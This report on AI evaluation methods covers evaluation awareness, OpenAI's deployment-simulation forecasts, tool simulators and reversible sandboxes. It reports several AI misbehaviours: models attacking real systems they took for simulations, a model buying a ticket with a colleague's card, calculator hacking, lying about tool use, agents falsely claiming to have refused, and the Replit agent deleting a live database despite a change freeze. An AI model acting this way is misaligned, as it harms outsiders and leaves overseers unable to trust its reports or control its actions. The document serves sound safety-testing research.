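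### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its hacking tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the conditions under which testing resumed. An automatic monitor now blocks any attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It does the same if a model unexpectedly gets internet access. Outside testers must verify the isolation before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, and have the model try to escape while people watch.

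They must also state what is in scope, and word the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access"). A statement of fact becomes false if somebody misconfigures a machine, and a model that then finds a connection has to explain why it is there. The instruction applies whether or not the connection exists.

Anthropic also added impossible and misconfigured tasks to its pre-release tests. These should catch the same failure next time, if the model does not recognise them as tests.

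### When a model suspects a test

Claude mistook the real world for a test. Testers have worried for longer about a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is the first step in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. This made it hard to tell whether the model was aligned or performing for an evaluator (Transformer, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*). A model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview of Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could tell tests from real use.

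Developers therefore also look at models' internal activity. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the rate was highest in scenarios where this would most undermine the results, such as those about resisting shutdown.

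The figures for later models count only transcripts in which the suspicion appears to have influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives them as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's models show the same trend. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

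How much this distorts the results is less clear. The LessWrong post complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Some arithmetic gives an idea of the size. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those, while in the rest it misbehaves at its true rate, m. The testers then observe

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

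If r is 43%, the true rate is about 1.8 times the observed rate, and a cautious developer could allow for that difference. At 98%, the true rate is 50 times the observed rate, which makes the test nearly worthless. The formula assumes the model recognises dangerous and harmless scenarios equally often. If it mostly recognises the dangerous ones, as the Mythos Preview figures suggest, even a moderate r can hide most of the problem.

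In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models have better judgement or are better at spotting the test.

Their results also suggest that "the model suspects a test" covers two different beliefs. A model may think that somebody is judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well and makes it look safer than it is. Or it may think that nothing around it is real, which can serve as an excuse to behave badly and can make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, yet it attacked in 32%. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models did serious harm only when they had said that the environment was simulated.

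### Four combinations of belief and fact

| Situation | Model believes it is in | Effect on safety | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A test | No outside harm if containment holds | Weak, because the belief may improve or worsen its behaviour |
| Test | The real world | No outside harm if containment holds | The best evidence available before release |
| Real world | A test | Dangerous, because the model may attack real people as if they were props | Revealing, but outsiders bear the cost |
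| Real world | The real world | Depends on the model's alignment and on safeguards | Direct evidence, but any harm is real |

The third combination also occurs outside hacking tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of the traffic from its own staff's use showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. If the same rate held for sessions, 7,600 in every million would show such signs.

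Testers want a model to believe a test is real, so they make their tests as lifelike as they can. But a model that cannot tell a lifelike test from the real world can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic suspects that training makes this worse, because so many training tasks are simulated that a model comes to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card after reasoning that it was in a sandbox. The guess was correct, but the habit is a bad one because the model could make the same guess in the real world and be wrong.

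Telling the model that nothing is real weakens the test as evidence and, if the statement turns out to be false, gives the model a justification for treating real systems as simulated. Saying nothing and making the test more realistic also has drawbacks, as AISI found when it supplied a live internet connection.

In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and as if the consequences may be real. If training achieved this, a model's suspicion that it was in a test would no longer matter much. But following the rule literally would spoil hacking tests, because a model that treats every target as possibly real may refuse a legitimate exercise and appear less capable than it is.

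Whether access is permitted is a better guide for the model than whether the target is real. Professional testers routinely attack real computers with the owner's consent, and a simulated computer can still be outside the limits of an exercise. Opus 4.7 already responded more to permission than to evidence that the target was real. In Anthropic's reruns, a record showing that the target was a long-established business made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced that share to zero.

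## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A test made up of real conversations gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method based on this idea, which it calls *deployment simulation*. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an older ChatGPT model, has an unreleased model answer instead, and measures how often the new answers break OpenAI's rules. It uses this rate to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in public, and can check the forecast after release.

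Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four OpenAI models. They see three weaknesses in ordinary safety tests. People can only write tests for failures they have already thought of. Developers usually pick difficult or hostile questions, so the scores don't show how often a failure happens in everyday use. And models often recognise that they are being tested.

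### How a replay works

Suppose a user asked an older model to compare two mortgages, read the answer, and then asked which would be cheaper over ten years. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the second question, deletes everything after it, and has the new model reply. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Cut each conversation just after the chosen message, before the old model's reply.
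3. Have the new model write that reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
4. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
5. Have another AI model, the grader, label each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast. The grader's instructions are now fixed.
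6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Choosing messages at random in the first step lets the developer estimate how often the model will give bad replies in real use, which a set of hard questions can't do. If 20 of 100,000 messages get a bad reply in the test, the developer can expect about 20 in every 100,000 in real use, as long as people keep asking for the same things.

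OpenAI replays only one reply per conversation and does not simulate what the user would say next. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The sixth step is unusual because it tests the developer's figure against what happens after release. A forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong, and everyone can see by how much, whereas nothing that happens after release can disprove a report that a model answered 95% of a set of hard questions safely. But the check only compares the same grader's labels before and after release. If the grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate of lying is twice as high as predicted.

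### The test on four models

OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The forecasts therefore don't cover uses such as a law firm feeding contracts to the model through its own program.

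The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released, when data on their real behaviour already existed. In a stricter test on GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, but they came after release, and a release gate would need them beforehand.

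After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures it compared its forecasts with. Both had made deployment simulation look better than it was.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. They compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI relies on this test when deciding whether to launch a model. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

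In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). The gap is large but is based on few cases. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

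The 92% figure is also hard to use in a release decision, because it covers only the rates that turned out to change a lot, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. A developer knows only which forecasts show a large change. By the published rates, 12 of the 27 forecasts did, and ten of those had the direction right. This is still a good result, and it is more relevant to the decision than the 92% figure.

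The forecast rates were also fairly close to the observed rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15 in 100,000. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

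That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that distinguishes the common kinds from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for simply assuming that the model would behave like GPT-5.2.

### Why assuming no change did as well

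Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this no-change assumption, and the data did not support it. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and the grader finds K bad replies among N, the score is

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p))

and a lower score is better. Deployment simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was slightly worse. To see what chance alone would produce, the team swapped the two methods' scores at random within each kind. Deployment simulation did at least as well as in the real data in 66% of the possible swaps (p = 0.66), so there was no sign of an advantage.

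The table shows some of the rates behind this result, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of no-change assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
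| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. The replays also had a built-in bias, which reduced accuracy most in those cases. Deployment simulation beat the no-change forecast for only three of the nine kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, compared with eight of the 11 whose rate changed more.

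The average also depends heavily on three rows of the table. Deployment simulation did much worse than the no-change assumption on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and much better on lying about tools, while the differences on the other 17 kinds nearly cancelled out. The overall comparison is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The success on lying about tools matters more to a developer than a small loss on harassment, because a safety test needs to catch a tripling and the no-change assumption can never predict one.

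The forecasts made before release did better on average than Challenging Prompts, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts were clearly better (p = 0.006), and after the corrections the advantage was borderline (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say the last figure should not count as confirmation, since they had seen the outcomes by then. The older test was also a weak baseline, because its designers did not intend it to measure frequency and the team had to convert its scores into rates by fitting a line through three earlier models.

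An error of less than a factor of two can reverse a release decision. Suppose a developer had decided not to release any model that produced harassment in more than 50 of every 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 36.5, then exceeded the limit with an actual rate of 63.4. The forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of harmful content, and a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a model that exceeds the limit. A developer using such a limit should require the forecast to be well below it.

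### The largest miss

*Calculator hacking* is an odd form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do a sum, and behaves as if it had searched for information.

With GPT-5.2, the grader found this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The replays with GPT-5.4 gave a forecast of 1.7, which would have meant that the problem had almost disappeared. The observed rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of

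35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21

Based on the forecast, OpenAI would have expected 17 cases in a million replies, but there were 352. Under the forecast, the rate would have fallen to less than a sixth of its earlier level, but it tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast might have stopped working on the problem just as it was getting worse. Assuming no change would have been off by only a factor of 3.2.

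Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method discovering a new misbehaviour. OpenAI used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations from an older model, and an automatic search for unknown misbehaviour found calculator hacking, which the older model had never done in those conversations. OpenAI ran this search after GPT-5.1's release but could have run it before. The same search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Discovering a behaviour is easier than measuring its rate, because it takes only a few clear examples and the replay doesn't have to trigger the behaviour exactly as often as real use does.

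One success is weak evidence of how many new behaviours the search would miss. The behaviour it found was fairly common. The search also covered only misaligned behaviour, so it would have missed a new kind of harmful content.

### Unfaithful replays and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' requests change. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in how often a behaviour occurred had to come from the replay environment.

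Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this same-model replay and P the rate in real use. Then

F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed traffic, and the second measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. These effects can cancel, so if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

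The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, where the total error was a factor of 21, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that it ran the replays on different software from the real ChatGPT, a mismatch it has since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search repeated months later returns different pages. In a separate experiment on coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools.

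OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That is reasonable for these four models, but they came out within seven months of each other and did broadly similar things, so the traffic was unlikely to change much.

For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than they did between one model and the next. This was partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions. The variation still suggests that a developer should replay the most recent conversations available, whereas OpenAI used conversations from a long period.

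### Whether models notice the replay

To find out whether replayed conversations look like tests, OpenAI gave complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. GPT-5.2 had also written the replies.

| Material | Share classed as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |

The traditional tests included coding exercises that involved no hacking, mathematics problems and tests of honesty. The model usually recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests came mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

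OpenAI also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how somebody might grade or monitor the reply. It found them in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and up to 76% of samples from tests designed to tempt a model to cheat.

This is a large improvement on the figures for Claude in Anthropic's behaviour tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style.

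Later evidence from coding work is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 0.76% mentioned earlier for the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still received 57% fewer. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, though the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

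The grader depends on written reasoning too. It can often tell a lie from an honest mistake only because the model wrote that it knew its answer was false. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. If that continues, forecast rates of dishonesty could fall even if the models are no more honest.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Outsiders can't run the same test, because OpenAI's conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats.

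Williams and colleagues took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had newer models write the last reply and compared the results with real ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for estimating roughly how common a problem is, but its predictions are too weak to decide between two similar models.

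Replaying public WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were two years older than the model. An outside tester with no access to OpenAI's data could therefore have found this behaviour.

The conversations are a poor match for how people use AI now. About two-thirds of the sample contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for one of them, concealing uncertainty.

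Because anyone can replay WildChat with any model, Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of its conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much.

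The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models when used as a judge. They repeated the comparison with a second judge, OpenAI's o3, and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 could have the same preference. A judge from another company would have been a better check.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI now publishes these forecasts for some models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes them for ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest predicted increase distinguishable from noise was in forbidden sexual content, from about 50 to 70 in 100,000 replies. Bad replies on mental health were predicted to fall from about 30 to 20 in 100,000. OpenAI judged that the higher rate of sexual content still met its safety bar, but did not give the bar as a number.

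The card also improves on the original method. OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two replays, so that biases affecting both models equally would cancel out. It also compared the GPT-5.5 replay with GPT-5.5's real record to measure how faithful the environment was before the new model became public. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

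OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol replays. After the miss with GPT-5.4, this result deserves little weight unless the improved replays also reproduce the known rate of calculator hacking for an earlier model.

The last step of the method is to check the forecasts after release, and OpenAI has already failed to do this once. It had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its replay software so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the model's actual behaviour. It promises to make this check a priority in future. To do that, it would have to preserve the old grader and settings alongside each forecast. Otherwise, the forecasts will never build up the track record that is supposed to distinguish them from other tests.

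Outside scrutiny has been light. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mostly repeated the paper's results and stated limits. One chance for closer scrutiny came in November 2026, when the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report its findings to the public as well as to the company.

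### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. The chance that a replay of one million conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a behaviour occurs about once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million will contain no cases about nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, a developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and the grader would still have to recognise it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases in that time.

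OpenAI does not expect the method, as used in its own experiments, to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The company still uses red-teaming and targeted tests for rare and severe failures.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total, and occurs in one of every 100,000 of them. A million replays of chemistry conversations would contain about ten cases, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 0.01 would give the overall rate of about one in 10 million. The method works only if the developer guesses the right group. If the failure occurs in conversations about gardening instead, replaying more chemistry conversations won't reveal it.

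### New abilities and effects on society

People ask a model for things they think it can do. If the old model could not run a small company's accounts, hardly anyone asked it to, so replaying its conversations won't show how the new model handles that work. Similarly, a criminal who found the old model useless for writing attack software will have stopped asking, but may come back when a better one appears. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. The forecasts are therefore likely to be least reliable for models far more capable than their predecessors, which are the releases people worry about most.

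Stopping after one reply makes this worse, because a more persuasive model might change what the user says next and lead the conversation somewhere no older one went. OpenAI found little benefit in simulating further turns in its early experiments, but those involved models that resembled each other.

A replay also leaves out everything that happens after the user closes the chat. One of OpenAI's 20 categories covers replies that encourage a user to become emotionally dependent on the model. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 10.6 in 100,000 and the observed rate was 32.1. Even a perfect forecast would not show whether users later saw less of their friends, or whether schools and employers changed their behaviour because millions of people were using the model.

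## Simulated tools and reversible environments for agents

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the old conversation contains most of what the new model needs to write its reply. An agent's behaviour also depends on files, servers and accounts outside the conversation. Suppose a coding agent ran three tests on a program, and a new model later repeats the session. If the new model runs a fourth test, the recording has no result for it. If the developer lets it use the live systems instead, the model might leak data or break a working service, the kind of harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues call this a dilemma, because rebuilding the exact state of everything the original session touched can be practically impossible.

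Developers can avoid this problem by either having another model imitate the tools or giving the agent a resettable copy of real software.

### Tools played by a language model

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early *tool simulator*, in 2023. The agent under test gets descriptions of its tools and calls them as usual, but the tools don't exist. GPT-4 reads each call and writes a response that a real tool might give.

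ToolEmu tests more for accidents than for malice. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's users make harmless requests that leave out something important. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill without saying which account to use, and a careless agent will guess. The simulated tools include bank accounts, patient records, smart locks and traffic controls, because giving an untested agent the real ones would be too risky.

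*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the ToolEmu simulator covers 311 tools and 144 test cases, and that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours with a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported were realistic. The survey calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the reported failures, not of all harmless runs. It also doesn't measure how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

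A simulator has to stay consistent as well as plausible. If an agent transfers $200 out of an account holding $500, every later response must show $300. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites research in which models predicted a program's results less accurately as the number of linked changes grew. Suppose a simulator handles each change correctly 99% of the time, independently. Its chance of getting 100 in a row right is

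0.99^100 ≈ 37%

and a coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls.

### OpenAI's coding sessions

OpenAI tried to make simulated tools accurate enough for forecasts. It used about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had worked with Codex, chosen at random from those for which it had the complete code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the main test, a newer model, GPT-5.5, redid the last turn of a session while GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator had four aids:

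- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. The recording also preserves accidents such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
- **The matching code.** A container holds the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run a command there and return the true output, as long as the command doesn't need the network or other outside systems.
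- **Past tool responses.** The simulator can search a database of calls and responses from other sessions to see what a tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look things up in online services but cannot change anything.

Suppose the new model repeats an old test, runs a different one, opens a colleague's bug report and posts a comment on it. The simulator can copy the first result from the recording, run the second test in the container and look up the bug report. But it has to invent the response to the comment, because posting it would change a live system. Reading is therefore easier to simulate faithfully than acting on the outside world, although safety tests are mainly about actions.

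To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the earlier part of a session and two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up. The test was demanding because OpenAI had AI agents improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds.

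### What 49.5% proves

This judge could not tell real sessions from simulated ones, but the simulated responses could still be wrong. For example, a simulator might report that all 212 of a program's tests passed when one would really have failed. The false report looks as real as a correct one, but it removes the failure, so testers can't learn whether the new model would have hidden it.

An average can also hide the sessions that matter most. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a dangerous action, and that the judge always spots the simulation in those but has to guess in the rest. The simulated version then wins

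0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 0% = 49.5%

of the time. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with a simulator that fails whenever something dangerous happens, though nothing suggests that this was the case.

The judge only read the sessions, but a model working inside one can investigate, for instance by running a command twice to see whether the outputs match. The judge and the simulator were also both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, and a later model might notice what the judge missed.

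A second check comes closer to what a developer needs to know. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with simulated tools and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real staff use. OpenAI did not compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in these sessions with that model's later behaviour.

Some of these aids suit coding unusually well, because a developer can copy code and run it again. They are harder to apply to an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because its results depend on what the suppliers think, which a developer can't copy into a container.

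### Snapshots, copies and undo

A developer who runs real software in a reversible environment needs to invent fewer responses. The basic tool is a saved copy, or *snapshot*. Copying every disk in full before each run would be slow, so many systems use *copy-on-write*. The copy initially shares all its data with the original, and the system stores new data only where the agent changes something. If an agent changes 2 gigabytes of a 100-gigabyte database, the copy takes up about 2 gigabytes of extra space. To reset it, the system discards those changes.

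*DeltaBox* (2026) gives typical times of 10 to 100 milliseconds for a copy-on-write snapshot of a disk and 0.2 to 2 seconds for one type of virtual machine. These speeds make thousands of resets practical. But the snapshot has to include running programs as well as files. Some coding-agent systems restore only the files, so a web server may keep using settings from a file that no longer exists.

Databases have long had another form of undo, the *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, extends this idea to an agent's work on files. The system keeps what it needs to reverse an operation until the user either aborts the operation or commits to it, and a committed operation can no longer be undone. In one variant, the system changes the real files immediately and saves the old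 ones, so a user who discovers a mistake much later can reverse that operation without losing the work done since.

A developer usually can't take a snapshot of a service that somebody else runs. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *compensating actions*, which are new operations that cancel earlier ones. Before changing a remote database, the system saves the old rows, and afterwards it records which rows the change affected. To undo a series of changes, it works backwards, restoring old rows and deleting new ones. In tests on system and database administration, managing state this way added only 1–3% to the time an agent took.

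The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a customer corrects her address after the agent's edit, restoring the old row could erase the correction. Planarian also rejects any request that it can't make reversible. This is a sensible way to protect a working agent, but it works poorly for testing before release, because the developer learns little about how the agent handles money if the system blocks every payment.

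### A deleted table, restored and scored

Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can remove 200 test accounts from a table of 12,000 customer accounts. The tester copies the database, takes a snapshot and gives the agent the task. The agent deletes the whole table, planning to rebuild it from a backup file. But the backup is a month old and lacks 300 recent customers. The agent rebuilds the table, removes the test accounts and reports that it has finished.

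Restoring the database removes the evidence, so the tester has to compare it with the snapshot first. The table should now hold 11,800 accounts, but it holds 11,500.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent finish the task? | No test accounts remain | Yes |
| Did it damage anything else? | 300 real customers are missing | Yes |
| Did it take an unsafe step? | It deleted the table without checking the backup | Yes |
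| Did it report the damage? | Its last message doesn't mention the missing customers | No |

The tester then loads the snapshot, confirms that all 12,000 accounts are back and starts the next run with a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent deletes the table in 4 of 100 runs, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%. On the live database, the company would have had to stop testing after the first deletion.

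A tester who checked only for leftover test accounts would have passed this run. Comparing the whole database reveals the missing customers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes one of the established tests that work this way, τ-bench, which gives agents customer-service tasks for shops and airlines and checks the final state of the database. If the backup had been up to date, the final database would have been correct even though the agent had taken the same risk. To detect that risk, the tester needs the log of what the agent did.

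Testers can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, found that some carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. It therefore checks the record of tool calls as well as the final message.

Few tests measure whether a mistake could have been repaired. *Always-On Agents* (2026) discusses several well-known tests, including τ-bench, and finds that none scores whether an agent left a way to reverse a payment, a deletion or a message. An agent that backs up a table before deleting it gets the same score as one that doesn't.

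### Agents that can go back

Some systems let the agent itself undo its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a stuck agent can choose an earlier point to return to. The system restores the files and the agent's working memory from that point and adds a note on what went wrong.

They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from its mistakes, and more when it could rewind. Rewinding also worked better than starting over after each failure. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse when a second model blocked actions that looked unsafe. Undo may therefore be a safeguard that hurts performance less than blocking does, at least when every mistake is in a file that the system can restore. Guo and colleagues report an even larger gain in a Mario platform game, where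 an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't.

These experiments measure what an agent achieves when it can try again, but a release decision often depends on what it does the first time. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly in 60% of attempts. If it has five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 99%

If it has five tasks and every mistake is permanent, its chance of getting through all five is

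0.6^5 ≈ 8%

The same agent looks almost perfect or almost useless, depending on whether somebody can reset its environment.

Testers and working agents also need different kinds of reset. A working agent should remember its failed attempts, so both systems pass that information on, but a tester who wants independent trials has to erase it, for the same reason Babcock and colleagues required a container to block information from earlier tests.

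### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using the agent to build an app. Fortune (2025) reports that he had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that it had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

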